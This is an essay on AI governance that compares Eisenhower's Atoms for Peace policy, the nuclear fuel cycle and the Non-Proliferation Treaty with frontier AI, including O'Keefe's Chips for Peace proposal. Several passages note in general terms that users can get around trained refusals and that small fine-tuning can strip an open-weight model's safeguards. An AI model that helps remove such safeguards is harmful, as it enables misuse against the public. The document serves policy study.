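# Atoms for Peace and civilian nuclear power as a precedent for AI that is both a product and a danger

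## How reactors and bombs share a technology, and how AI products and AI dangers do

Atoms for Peace was the United States policy of sharing civilian nuclear technology with other countries in exchange for pledges to use it peacefully. President Dwight Eisenhower announced it in December 1953. It led in 1957 to the founding of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes nuclear energy and inspects nuclear sites to check that their material is used only for peaceful purposes. The policy was a response to a dual-use technology, one with both civilian and military uses. Artificial intelligence (AI) now raises a similar problem. The companies that build the most capable models sell them for ordinary work, and the same models can help someone write malicious software or plan an attack. Many writers on AI policy have looked to the nuclear case for guidance, and *The Nuclear Analogy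 in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that do so. How far the comparison holds depends first on how the two technologies work and on where the useful and dangerous applications of each begin to differ.

### From ore to spent fuel

Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, forms of the same element whose atoms differ slightly in weight. More than 99% of it is uranium-238, and about 0.7% is uranium-235. The rarer isotope matters most because it can sustain a chain reaction. When a neutron strikes a uranium-235 nucleus, the nucleus splits, releasing energy and two or three more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. A reactor holds this reaction steady and uses the heat to make steam for a turbine. In a bomb, the reaction grows uncontrolled. Reactors and bombs both need fissile material, which is uranium or plutonium that can sustain the reaction.

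The nuclear fuel cycle consists of the industrial steps before and after the reactor. *Nuclear Fuel Cycle Overview*, from the World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body, gives typical quantities for running a large power reactor (1,000 megawatts of electricity) for a year. Miners dig 20,000 to 400,000 tonnes of ore. A mill crushes the ore and extracts 249 tonnes of uranium oxide, a powder called yellowcake. A conversion plant turns the powder into uranium hexafluoride, which becomes a gas at fairly low temperatures. An enrichment plant takes in this gas, containing 211 tonnes of uranium, and produces 24.3 tonnes enriched to 4.5% uranium-235. The rest is depleted uranium, or "tails". A fuel factory bakes the enriched uranium into ceramic pellets and seals them in metal tubes, which spend about three years in the reactor.

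While the fuel is in the reactor, some of its uranium-238 absorbs neutrons without splitting and turns, over hours and days, into plutonium-239, which is also fissile. About half of the plutonium splits in the reactor and supplies roughly a third of its energy. The rest is still there when the operator removes the spent fuel, which is about 96% uranium, 3% waste and 1% plutonium. The reactor in the example discharges some 280 kilograms of plutonium and other heavy elements a year. Designers have looked for ways to make this plutonium less useful for weapons, but an ordinary power reactor inevitably produces it.

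The operator can store the spent fuel, which is hot and intensely radioactive, or send it for reprocessing. A reprocessing plant dissolves the fuel and chemically separates the plutonium and uranium from the waste. The civilian purpose is to make new fuel from the recovered material. The economic case for this is weak where uranium is cheap. *The Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2021), from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, describes mining more uranium as cheaper and easier.

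The Center's fact sheet lists seven steps from mine to reprocessing plant. All seven belong to a peaceful program, and none on its own reveals an intention to build weapons. But collecting enough fissile material is the hardest part of making a bomb, and only two of the steps, enrichment and reprocessing, produce it in a form that a weapon-maker can use. An enrichment plant does so if its owner keeps enriching past the level that reactors need, while a reprocessing plant does so in ordinary operation.

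According to *Global stocks and production of fissile materials, 2024*, by Friess, Kütt and colleagues, uranium with less than 20% uranium-235 counts as low-enriched, and anything richer counts as highly enriched. Most power reactors use fuel of up to 5%, while weapons-grade uranium is usually above 90%. The IAEA and most national regulators follow the 20% convention, but specialists differ somewhat on where the line should be. Friess and colleagues write that uranium above 10% could in theory be used in a practical weapon, whereas the physicist John Holdren, in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*, an explainer of May 2026, considers even 20% hardly practical. For plutonium, weapon designers prefer a mixture with more than 90% plutonium-239. Spent power-reactor fuel contains a mixture with only 50 to 60%, which Friess and colleagues still class as usable in weapons. They conclude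 that every state with a reactor or an enrichment plant has some capability to make material for a bomb.

Few states have either of the two sensitive kinds of plant, enrichment and reprocessing. SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, lists significant enrichment facilities in 14 states in its 2026 Yearbook. Argentina's and Japan's showed no recent sign of production, and Iran's were in an uncertain condition after military attacks. Friess and colleagues list reprocessing plants in ten states, though Japan had yet to start its plant and Britain had closed its own. Holdren judges reprocessing to be more demanding, more dangerous and harder to hide than enrichment. Enrichment is more disputed at present, and US policy on the same technology differs by country. Mintz and Sharp (2026), in *Balancing global uranium enrichment needs and proliferation risks*, point out that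 the Trump administration has insisted on zero enrichment in Iran, and has been ready to use force to get it, while supporting a process toward enrichment in South Korea and apparently leaving the possibility open for Saudi Arabia.

### How much of the work a civilian plant has already done

An enrichment plant sorts uranium atoms by weight, usually by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges. The heavier uranium-238 drifts outward, leaving the gas near the center slightly richer in uranium-235. Each centrifuge separates very little, so plants pass the gas through many in turn. Specialists measure the effort in separative work units (SWU). *Iran's Stockpile of Highly Enriched Uranium* (Goldston, 2026) defines separative work as the number of centrifuges multiplied by the time they run and the separating power of each. The work needed per kilogram depends only on the concentrations of uranium-235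 in the feed, the product and the depleted leftovers (tails), regardless of the type of machine.

Holdren calculates that by the time a plant has enriched uranium to reactor grade, at 5%, it has already spent more of the effort needed to reach weapons grade, at 93%, than most people would guess. He starts from natural uranium at 0.7% and assumes that the plant leaves 0.3% in the tails, a typical choice.

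- Making one kilogram of 5% uranium for a power reactor takes 7.29 SWU.
- If the owner then uses this reactor-grade uranium as feed, each kilogram of 93% product consumes 19.7 kilograms of it. The figure follows from the conservation of uranium-235: (93 − 0.3) ÷ (5 − 0.3) = 19.7.
- The work already embodied in that feed is 19.7 × 7.29 = 143.6 SWU.
- Going from 5% to 93% takes a further 58.0 SWU, for a total of 201.6.

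The share already spent is 143.6 ÷ 201.6, or 71%.

The early stages of enrichment take the most work because there is so much more uranium-238 to remove, as nuclear security specialist Sébastien Philippe explains in WTOP's *A primer on uranium enrichment as Iran’s nuclear program faces scrutiny* (2026). Among 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, 7 are uranium-235. To make those 7 atoms 5% of what remains, a plant has to remove about 860 atoms of uranium-238. To reach 93%, it has to remove only about 132 more. By this count, reaching 5% would take 87% of the work needed to reach 93%. The correct share is 71%, because the count ignores the uranium-235 that escapes into the tails and separative work does not rise in strict proportion to the number of atoms removed.

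Each further increase in enrichment takes less work at higher levels. Before the attacks of June 2025, Iran had accumulated about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, well above the level power reactors use. Goldston calculates that Iran had already done 99% of the work needed to enrich this stock to 90%. Holdren calculates 97% for enrichment to 93%.

A civilian enrichment plant therefore shortens the path to a weapon. Most of the enrichment work needed for weapons-grade uranium has already gone into its stock of reactor fuel, and its machines can do the rest because the physical process is the same at every level. The plant is also large by military standards, since reactors consume enriched uranium by the tonne and weapons need it by the kilogram. Holdren puts the needs of one large power reactor at about 146,000 separative work units (SWU) a year, which would cover the enrichment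 for more than a dozen weapons. Before the strikes, Iran had an estimated 60,000 to 100,000 SWU of yearly capacity, too little to fuel its single power reactor at Bushehr but in theory enough, even at the lower estimate, for about six weapons a year. Holdren does not think the size of that capacity settles its purpose. He lists a weapons option, insurance against a cutoff of Russian fuel, and a first step toward fueling later reactors domestically as possible purposes, and thinks some combination is most likely.

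The 71% applies to enrichment alone. It excludes building the weapon, for which Holdren reports estimates of between a month and a year in Iran's case, and the chance that inspectors notice. It also applies only to a country with access to an enrichment plant. A country that imports its reactor fuel has uranium with most of the enrichment work done but cannot do the rest, which is part of the reasoning behind fuel banks (reserves a state can draw on if its supplier cuts it off for political reasons). Russia also takes back the used fuel from Iran's Bushehr reactor, so the plutonium in it leaves the country.

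### How developers make and sell a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. It is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. The weights start out random, so the model at first produces nonsense. To train it, a developer runs enormous quantities of text, computer code and other data through it. For each passage, the training software compares the model's prediction of what comes next with what actually comes next, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After many such corrections, the weights encode much of the structure of the data, including how working programs fit together and how biologists describe experiments. Developers don't program these abilities individually, and nobody can point to the particular weights that hold one of them.

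A second round, post-training, uses smaller and more carefully chosen material to make the model follow instructions, work through problems in steps and decline certain requests. Fine-tuning is any further training of this kind on a finished model, and both developers and customers can do it. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts with nominees from over 30 countries and intergovernmental organizations. The money goes to data, specialized staff and, above all, computing.

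The computing runs on specialized chips, mostly graphics processors (GPUs), in large data centers. The chips are scarce and unevenly spread. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the United States has roughly three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China about 15%. The United States restricts exports of the best chips, but some still get through. By December 2025, its Justice Department had broken up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia processors.

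Training produces a file of numbers, called the model's weights. Anyone with a copy can run the model and alter it, so the developer's main commercial decision is whether to release the file. With hosted access, the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and customers send requests over a network. The developer can record those requests, refuse some of them and close accounts. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the file for anyone to download. Users can then run it on their own machines and fine-tune it without any continuing tie to the developer. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, regards open-weight models as one of the few ways for countries without large data centers to have their own AI capacity, and he argues against simple restrictions on them. He also grants that the same openness lets users remove a model's safeguards. The *International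 AI Safety Report* adds that no one can recall an open-weight model after release.

Running a model is far cheaper than making one, and the gap has been widening. Gomes cites Stanford's AI Index, which reports that the price of running a system at the level of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Smaller open-weight models now run on consumer hardware. Anyone who obtains a model's file therefore faces a low barrier to using it, even though the barrier to making it was very high.

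### Why the product and the danger are the same skill

A company might pay for a model to examine its software for security flaws. The model reads the code, finds a place where an outsider could take control, and may write a short program to prove it. The company then repairs the flaw. An intruder who gave the same model the same code would look for the same flaw and much the same program, but use them to break in. Both uses require the same skill. They differ in who owns the software and what the person does next, which a model often can't reliably determine. A developer also couldn't easily train a model to be good at helping the company but bad at helping the intruder. The *International AI Safety Report* mentions a competition in which an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision, identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. That ability is a selling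 point to defenders, but the report leaves open whether attackers or defenders gain more from such tools overall.

In biology, too, a model that can explain a protocol, work out why an experiment failed and propose the next one would help both a laboratory and someone hoping to make a pathogen into a weapon. In 2025 several developers released models with additional safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. Here, though, the person still has to obtain and handle the materials, and the *International AI Safety Report* describes it as difficult to assess how much those physical barriers still hold people back.

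Product and danger are more closely joined in AI than in nuclear power. A household that buys nuclear electricity gets nothing that could go into a bomb. A government that buys a reactor does get plutonium, but it is locked in spent fuel and can be extracted only with a reprocessing plant. If the government wants to use the uranium fuel instead, somebody has to supply the last 58 SWU of enrichment, from 5% to 93%. The customer of an AI company buys the capability directly. A cyberattack requires no comparable stage of further manufacture. The obstacles are model safeguards, such as trained refusals and filters on requests, which users can still sometimes get around. Where users can also fine-tune the model, research that Gomes reviews shows that a very small amount of further training can undo the refusals, at a negligible fraction of the original cost. He stresses that this applies to hosted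 models too if the developer sells fine-tuning as a service. A developer can close off that route by not selling fine-tuning and keeping its weights secure.

### The two chains side by side

Hatz found that writers who apply nuclear controls to AI usually treat chips as the counterpart of fissile material, because both are physical inputs that few suppliers can provide. But chips are more like centrifuges than uranium, because they process something else and are not used up. A model's weights are closer to fissile material in one respect, since they are what an illicit user needs to obtain. Unlike plutonium, however, weights can be copied, so someone can take them without leaving anything missing. Hatz records a related objection from critics of the analogy, who say that AI is digital and hard to detect.

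This affects what an outside body could count. It can count a good deal of nuclear material. IPFM's *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026), from the International Panel on Fissile Materials, puts the world total at the beginning of 2025 at about 1,240 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 570 tonnes of separated plutonium. Most of the uranium is in weapons or available for them. Another 430 tonnes of material, all of it plutonium, is neither, and Britain and France alone declare well over 200 tonnes of that as civilian. The totals are less certain than they look. SIPRI estimates Russia's military uranium at 672 tonnes, plus or minus 120, and that margin is larger than the known stocks of all states other than Russia and the United States put together. International inspectors or other monitors cover only 165 of the 430 tonnes of plutonium. Counting has been much tighter in states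 without nuclear weapons. IPFM reports that all their highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium was under safeguards at the beginning of 2025, meaning that the IAEA and its European counterpart accounted for it and inspected it. Iran has since become an exception. SIPRI lists its highly enriched uranium as unsafeguarded as of March 2026.

For AI, the countable things are chips, data centers and the computing used in a training run. European Union law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. Such a threshold covers the training of the largest models but less of what happens afterward. The *International AI Safety Report* finds that improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing at the time of use, and less from size alone.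 Gomes objects that the changes that remove safeguards are far too small to register. For an open-weight model, no one can say how many copies exist or what their owners do with them.

| | Civilian nuclear power | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce input | Enrichment capacity and fissile material. Uranium ore is about as common as tin. | Advanced chips and the data centers that house them, along with specialized staff and money. |
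| Sensitive step | Enrichment beyond reactor grade; reprocessing of spent fuel. | Training a highly capable model; letting the weights out, by release or theft; fine-tuning that removes model safeguards. |
| Product | Electricity for the consumer. The state that owns the reactor also gets plutonium in spent fuel. | The capability itself, through hosted access or as a file of open weights. |
| What can be copied | Knowledge of how to build and run the plants, slowly and with effort. The material cannot be copied. | The weights, exactly and at almost no cost. The chips cannot be copied in this way. |
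| What can be counted | Uranium and plutonium by weight; enrichment capacity in SWU. | Chips, data centers and training computation. Copies of open weights, and what people do with them, cannot be counted. |

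## What Atoms for Peace offered and what it built, 1946 to 1970

In January 1946, five months after the bombing of Hiroshima, the US government set up a committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, to work out how the world might control atomic energy. A board of consultants wrote the plan. David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power and development agency, chaired the board, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer was its most influential scientist. The State Department published the plan in March as the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), usually called *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*. The report proposed much more extensive international control than governments later established.

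### International ownership

The consultants proposed an Atomic Development Authority, a body under the United Nations that would itself carry out every "intrinsically dangerous" operation. They thought it unrealistic to rely on a treaty outlawing atomic weapons, and they did not believe that adding international inspectors would make such a treaty safe. The Authority would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium deposits, do all the mining and refining, and run all the enrichment plants and plutonium-producing reactors. It alone would research nuclear explosives, partly so that it would be the first to know if some new material turned out to be dangerous.

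Nations and their companies would keep the rest. They could run research reactors, make radioactive isotopes for medicine and industry and, in time, operate power reactors. They would need a license for a reactor and would lease its fuel from the Authority. The Authority would first "denature" the fuel by mixing in other isotopes, which the consultants thought would make it hard to use in a bomb. The Authority would also review reactor designs. A power reactor, for instance, should have no place where its operator could insert uranium or thorium to breed new fissile material.

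*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* favored ownership over inspection because ownership would make violations easier to identify. If nations could mine uranium for peaceful purposes, an inspector who found a mine would still have to learn where the ore was going. Under the report's scheme, only the Authority could mine, so any other mine would be a violation: "it is not the motive but the operation which is illegal". The consultants granted that a determined government could camouflage a single site. But they argued that the route from mine to bomb had so many large and unusual steps that nobody could hide a whole program big enough to be a threat. They also expected the Authority to have better inspectors than a pure police force would, because engineers who visited a reactor to advise its operators would understand what they were looking at.

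The consultants knew that a country might one day seize the plants on its soil. They proposed spreading plants and stockpiles among countries so that no country would gain a frightening advantage by doing so. They did not work out how to distribute them, or how to pay for the mines the Authority took over, and said only that such problems were manageable.

The Truman administration adopted the scheme, and the financier Bernard Baruch took it to the United Nations in June 1946, adding penalties for violators that no Security Council veto could block. The Soviet Union would not give up its veto and wanted the United States to surrender its bombs before any control system began. The United States intended to keep them until the system worked.

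### The speech of December 1953

For the next seven years, American policy was to keep nuclear technology secret. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a monopoly on nuclear science and reactor technology. Until 1952 the country put nearly all its nuclear effort into weapons and other military uses, according to *United States Civilian Nuclear Power Policy, 1954-1984*, a history by the Department of Energy's historians (Holl, Anders and Buck, 1986).

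Secrecy had not preserved the American monopoly on atomic weapons. In *Atoms for Peace Speech*, Eisenhower (1953) told the UN General Assembly on December 8 that Britain and Canada also knew how to make them, and that the Soviet Union had set off a series of atomic devices, at least one of them thermonuclear. He said the knowledge "will eventually be shared by others, possibly all others", and that even a larger arsenal could not protect a country from the damage of a surprise attack.

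Eisenhower's proposal took up a few paragraphs near the end of his speech. The governments "principally involved", including the Soviet Union, would hand over uranium and fissile material from their stockpiles to a new international atomic energy agency. The agency would keep this material in a "bank" that scientists would make safe against sudden seizure. It would allocate the material to agriculture, medicine and, as a special purpose, electricity for "power-starved areas". The first contributions would be small, and Eisenhower left the ratios and procedures to private talks.

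Under this plan, only the nuclear powers had to give anything. Eisenhower hoped that their contributions would begin to reduce the destructive power of the world's stockpiles, open a new channel for talks, and show other peoples that the great powers cared about something besides armaments. The other countries would get material, expertise and eventually electricity. He did not ask them to renounce the bomb or admit inspectors. He recommended the pool because it could start without the suspicion that surrounded every plan for worldwide inspection. Hatz and a co-author call this exchange of technology for restraint a "grand bargain". The term fairly describes the agreements and the treaty that followed, but the speech did not include the recipients' half of the bargain.

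Eisenhower also dropped the central idea of 1946, which was to keep nations from owning the plants that make nuclear material. Under his plan, an international agency would hold some of the material, but nations could still own the plants.

### Why Washington made the offer

The government's secret papers were more open about the program's Cold War aims. The State Department and AEC (1957) listed its objectives in a progress report for the National Security Council, the president's forum for foreign and military policy. The objectives were to maintain American leadership in peaceful nuclear technology, develop it quickly in "free nations", hold those nations together, forestall Soviet exploitation of the field, secure access to foreign uranium, and prevent diversion. Diversion comes last, though the order may not be a ranking.

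The Council had argued over the program two years earlier. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 236th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955), some members doubted that reactors abroad were affordable or that American secrets would be safe. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles answered that dropping Atoms for Peace would be disastrous for foreign policy. He said the United States had been offering humanity a great benefit for over a year and would be in serious trouble if the offer proved "a dud and a bluff." He also dreaded the Soviets getting ahead. Henry Cabot Lodge, the ambassador to the United Nations, reported that the speech had transformed attitudes there toward the United States. Robert Cutler, who ran the Council's business for Eisenhower, objected that promising cheap atomic power to countries too undeveloped to use it was "a cruel deception."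 Eisenhower was impatient with this objection and with worries about cost, and pointed out that people in Paris were paying $62 a ton for coal.

In 1957 the State Department and AEC reported that the peaceful program had also made the American position more acceptable abroad during three years of intense propaganda against nuclear weapons and their testing. They admitted that nobody could measure the effect.

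Exports were another motive. A history by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) cites both Soviet advances in weapons and commercial competition from Canada and Britain as reasons for abandoning secrecy. By early 1957 about a dozen American companies were offering research reactors to foreign buyers. Morehead Patterson, who represented the United States in the international atomic energy negotiations, was also president of American Machine & Foundry, according to Time's *The Atom Keeping a Pledge*. The firm's nuclear subsidiary had sold at least four research reactors abroad by 1957.

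The policy rested on the belief that the technology would spread anyway. Holl and colleagues write that Eisenhower regarded American nuclear science as a "wasting asset", since other nations would eventually develop the same capability themselves. If so, the United States would gain little by withholding the technology and should trade it for influence while its lead lasted. The argument was strong in the case of Britain or France, which had their own scientists and programs, but much weaker for a country like the Dominican Republic, which by 1957 had an arrangement with an American manufacturer for a small power reactor.

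### The 1954 Act and what went abroad

Eisenhower could not carry out the offer under the 1946 law, so Congress wrote a new law. The fight over it was mostly about whether public or private companies should control nuclear power at home, and it included one of the longest filibusters in Senate history. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies own reactors, though the government still owned the fissile material. It also allowed the AEC to declassify information for peaceful uses and to exchange technical information with other countries.

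Section 123 of the Act required the United States to conclude a formal agreement with a country before sending it reactor fuel or restricted information. Officials still call these 123 agreements. Under the original version, the partner had to guarantee that it would maintain agreed security measures, would not use what it received for weapons, weapons research or any other military purpose, and would not pass any of it on without authorization. The president had to find that the agreement posed no unreasonable risk to American security, and the text then went before a congressional committee for 30 days. American law thus added the peaceful-use pledge that the speech had left out, through a separate agreement with each country.

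The number of agreements grew quickly. In February 1957 the State Department and AEC counted 43, but the countries they list by name account for only 41, of which 33 were for research and eight for power. Argentina, Iran, Israel, Pakistan and South Korea were on the research list. Holl and colleagues count 38 research and 14 power agreements by 1961, with 37 countries and West Berlin.

The main hardware was research reactors, which are small reactors that supply neutrons for experiments and for making isotopes, and do not generate electricity. The US government offered to pay half the cost of one, up to $350,000, and leased the enriched fuel. By early 1957, six American manufacturers had contracts for 16 research reactors abroad. The State Department and AEC count 12 buyer countries, but their table names only ten, including Brazil, Denmark, Greece, Japan and West Germany.

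The United States shared knowledge faster than hardware. Lewis Strauss, the AEC chairman who had looked forward in 1954 to electricity "too cheap to meter", told the Council in 1955 that the country was giving interested nations 200 linear feet of declassified books and bringing in about 300 foreign students. By February 1957, the school of nuclear science and engineering at Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, had graduated 116 foreign students from 34 countries.

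The largest single release of information came in August 1955, at a United Nations conference in Geneva on the peaceful uses of atomic energy. The United States had proposed the conference and supplied much of the technical material. The State Department and AEC later called it the program's greatest concrete accomplishment to date. *Atoms for Peace, Scientific Internationalism and Scientific Intelligence*, by the historian John Krige, puts more weight on the conference's political use. It treats the spread of reactor technology at Geneva as part of a campaign for "hearts and minds", in which scientists appealed to internationalism for national ends. In December 1956, the United States, Britain and Canada agreed to release all the information needed to design, build and operate civilian power reactors. A 123 agreement could attach conditions to a reactor or a shipment of fuel, but not to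 published information, which was available to everyone.

Power reactors came more slowly. In early 1957 neither Western Europe nor Japan had a reactor running solely to produce electricity, but their plans were large. Euratom, the nuclear community that six Western European countries were forming, was aiming for 15 million kilowatts by 1967. The first joint program it discussed with Washington was much smaller, described by the State Department as one million kilowatts of American-type reactors by 1963. By 1960 higher European coal production and cheap Middle Eastern oil had weakened the case for even this smaller program. American firms did win two large orders in Italy, one of them in open competition. By the mid-1970s the GAO, which audits federal programs for Congress, put nuclear exports since the start of the program in the billions of dollars.

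American-type reactors ran on enriched uranium, so their owners needed a continuing supply of it. The State Department and AEC noted in 1957 that India and, to a lesser degree, Japan were reluctant to depend on the United States and seemed to be planning their own sources of nuclear material. France and Germany showed similar interests but also wanted enriched-uranium reactors.

### How the fuel pool shrank

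Eisenhower's bank depended on both superpowers contributing uranium. The Soviet Union declined the disarmament half of the proposal, in which the nuclear powers would slow the arms race by placing weapons material under international control. It dropped its early opposition to the agency itself and joined the negotiations. But without a matching Soviet contribution, a gift of American uranium was foreign aid and could not bring about the joint reduction in arsenals that Eisenhower had hoped for.

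In February 1956 Eisenhower set aside 20,000 kilograms of uranium-235 for peaceful use abroad. That October, at the conference that approved the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency, Strauss read out Eisenhower's promise to make 5,000 of those kilograms available to the agency. The United States would also match the total that other members made available before July 1960. By February 1957 it had committed about 11,200 kilograms, including roughly 6,200 for individual countries under 123 agreements. Except for small quantities for research and testing, the exported uranium was to be enriched to no more than 20%, a level officials described as below weapons quality.

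Washington had reason to prefer bilateral agreements because, as Holl and colleagues explain, they gave it more economic and political leverage and more control over what the recipients did. The Senate was wary of the agency for other reasons, among them isolationism, anti-communism and dislike of foreign aid, and it required congressional approval for every transfer of American material to the agency.

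The IAEA therefore opened in 1957 responsible for both promotion and inspection, but with little fuel to distribute. It could still be useful as a go-between, and in 1960 the United States assisted Finland and Yugoslavia through it, according to the *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC* by James Lay, executive secretary of the National Security Council.

The change from a central bank to bilateral supply also changed the security problem. A bank would have kept material in one guarded place until someone had an approved use for it. Bilateral supply put it in reactors in many countries, so the inspection that Eisenhower had hoped to postpone became necessary from the start. The 123 agreements provided for it, but by early 1957 no American inspector had made a visit, because no country had received much enriched uranium. The Council had told the State Department and AEC to prevent diversion of the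 material that the United States supplied. The two agencies noticed that this objective left out the plutonium that reactors would make from that material, which appeared to be an equally important problem. As a partial answer, the government offered to buy the plutonium back at $12 a gram and promised to use it only for peaceful purposes.

### The treaty

Through the 1960s, safeguards covered particular reactors and shipments, under the agreements that supplied them. A country with an inspected reactor could build another without inspection. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970, closed this gap for its members.

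The Non-Proliferation Treaty divides its members into two classes. States that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) count as nuclear-weapon states and promise not to help others get the bomb. All other members promise not to make or acquire one. Under Article III, they must also accept IAEA safeguards on all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities, including any they produce themselves. In return, Article IV recognizes an "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and calls for the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. Article VI requires all members to pursue negotiations on disarmament in good faith, a weaker form of what Eisenhower had wanted his proposed pool of nuclear material to achieve.

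Because Article IV of the NPT does not exclude enrichment or reprocessing, a member without nuclear weapons may build plants for either, provided that it declares them, accepts inspection and uses them only for peaceful purposes. Lilienthal's consultants had tried to spare inspectors from having to judge a plant's purpose by proposing to make it illegal for any nation to have such a plant. Under the NPT, a plant's legality depends on its purpose, so inspectors have to establish whether a permitted plant is being used for a prohibited purpose.

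The treaty binds only the states that join it. In 1957, American officials described India as apparently determined to avoid safeguards. India did not join the treaty, and it tested a nuclear device in 1974. Israel and Pakistan have never joined either.

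## The case for copying the bargain

The bomb has spread less widely than Eisenhower's speech suggested it might. Nine states now have nuclear weapons, and most countries with civilian nuclear programs never built any. People who want a similar bargain for AI start from that record. Belfield (2024) writes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that most assessments find the IAEA remarkably successful at building agreement on safeguards, promoting nuclear energy and monitoring for violations. Klein and Patrick, in the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), call the agency's overall record impressive despite notable failures, particularly over North Korea. The number of nuclear states doesn't show whether sharing civilian technology helped to keep that number down.

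The other starting point is that a ban on advanced AI looks unworkable. In *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023), OpenAI founders Altman, Brockman and Sutskever argued that stopping superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail, because the benefits are so large and the cost of building it keeps falling. If a ban won't work, countries need a reason to accept limits. Access to other people's models may be reason enough for a country that couldn't build a frontier model anyway. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) cites earlier research suggesting that formally guaranteeing weaker states a share in the benefits can lead some of them to drop out of a race for powerful AI.

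### Chips for Peace

Cullen O'Keefe, who used to work at OpenAI, modeled *Chips for Peace* (2024) on Eisenhower's speech. It proposes that the United States and its democratic allies form a group of states bound by three commitments. Most countries willing to accept all three could join.

Members would first commit to regulating the frontier developers on their territory under common safety standards, which would cover only risks of global catastrophe. Developers would test each model for specific dangerous capabilities before deploying it. If the tests found none, only ordinary national law would apply. Otherwise, the rules would determine whether and how the developer could deploy the model. O'Keefe expects basic technical safeguards and normal policing to be enough in many cases. Governments would find the developers by monitoring the companies that use the most cloud computing.

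Under the second commitment, benefit-sharing, the states that stand to gain most from frontier AI would have to contribute to programs for the rest. Recipients could choose among subsidized access to deployed models, help adapting them to local needs, computing capacity reserved for running them, investment in their own expertise, and cash. O'Keefe wants the likely recipients to lead the writing of these terms. He notes that some people in the Global South feel the IAEA's programs fell short of their promises, and that China may offer technology with fewer conditions.

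Under the third commitment, nonproliferation, members would stop outsiders from stealing high-risk models, and from building or buying them except on terms the members set. They would require developers to protect their weights from theft and coordinate export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. The controls could later extend to large amounts of cloud computing and to the weights of dangerous models.

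Each commitment would be weak alone. A country that regulated strictly while others did not could lose investment and skilled people to them, and a catastrophe abroad could still reach it. Export controls can reduce that danger, but excluded countries gain nothing from them and have a motive to evade them. Benefit-sharing gives those countries an incentive to cooperate and compensates members for the cost of regulation. Without the other two commitments, though, sharing would only spread the capability.

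O'Keefe would enforce the bargain through the supply of chips. By his figures, the United States and its allies contribute more than 90% of the value of the semiconductor supply chain. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes 90% of advanced AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed to produce them. The group could expel a member that broke the rules and cut off its access to frontier hardware and software. An intergovernmental organization would write the standards, and governments would put them into national law. The organization's experts would carry out inspections, members would review one another, and the strongest members would also use their intelligence services. O'Keefe thinks governments guard their sovereignty too closely to accept an international body with direct authority over AI companies. On this point he follows Eisenhower and the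 NPT rather than the 1946 plan for international ownership.

O'Keefe warns that, under the second commitment, a country could join, collect its share of computing and model weights, and then leave with both. The shared benefits therefore have to be useful to recipients but still safe if they defect, and he thinks the scheme may depend on finding ways to do both. The items on his list differ considerably in how safe they are after a defection. A supplier can end hosted access by closing an account. A defector would keep its chips, but they become outdated, while a copy of the weights keeps working indefinitely. So the safest things to share are those the recipient controls least, which fits badly with O'Keefe's wish to empower recipients.

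O'Keefe acknowledges other weaknesses. Chips have many more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium, and nobody yet knows whether inspectors could verify compliance at an acceptable cost. His plan works best if private companies do most frontier development and governments regulate them in good faith, but governments may regulate national champions leniently or build frontier systems themselves. An independent Chinese chip industry would seriously weaken the plan unless China joined. *Seizing Global AI Regulation*, a supportive student commentary in JOLT Digest, argues that the United States would gain from sharing its most advanced technology, partly because China might otherwise make the offer first. It recommends admitting countries that could become technologically independent, even if they are not fully like-minded.

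### Who would enforce the trade

Altman and his co-authors wanted an international body like the IAEA to oversee any project above a certain level of capability or computing power. It could inspect projects, require audits, test them against safety standards and restrict their deployment. Companies could begin by adopting parts of this voluntarily, and individual governments could follow. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, soon endorsed the idea. The proposed powers correspond to the IAEA's policing role, and developers would essentially get permission to continue in return.

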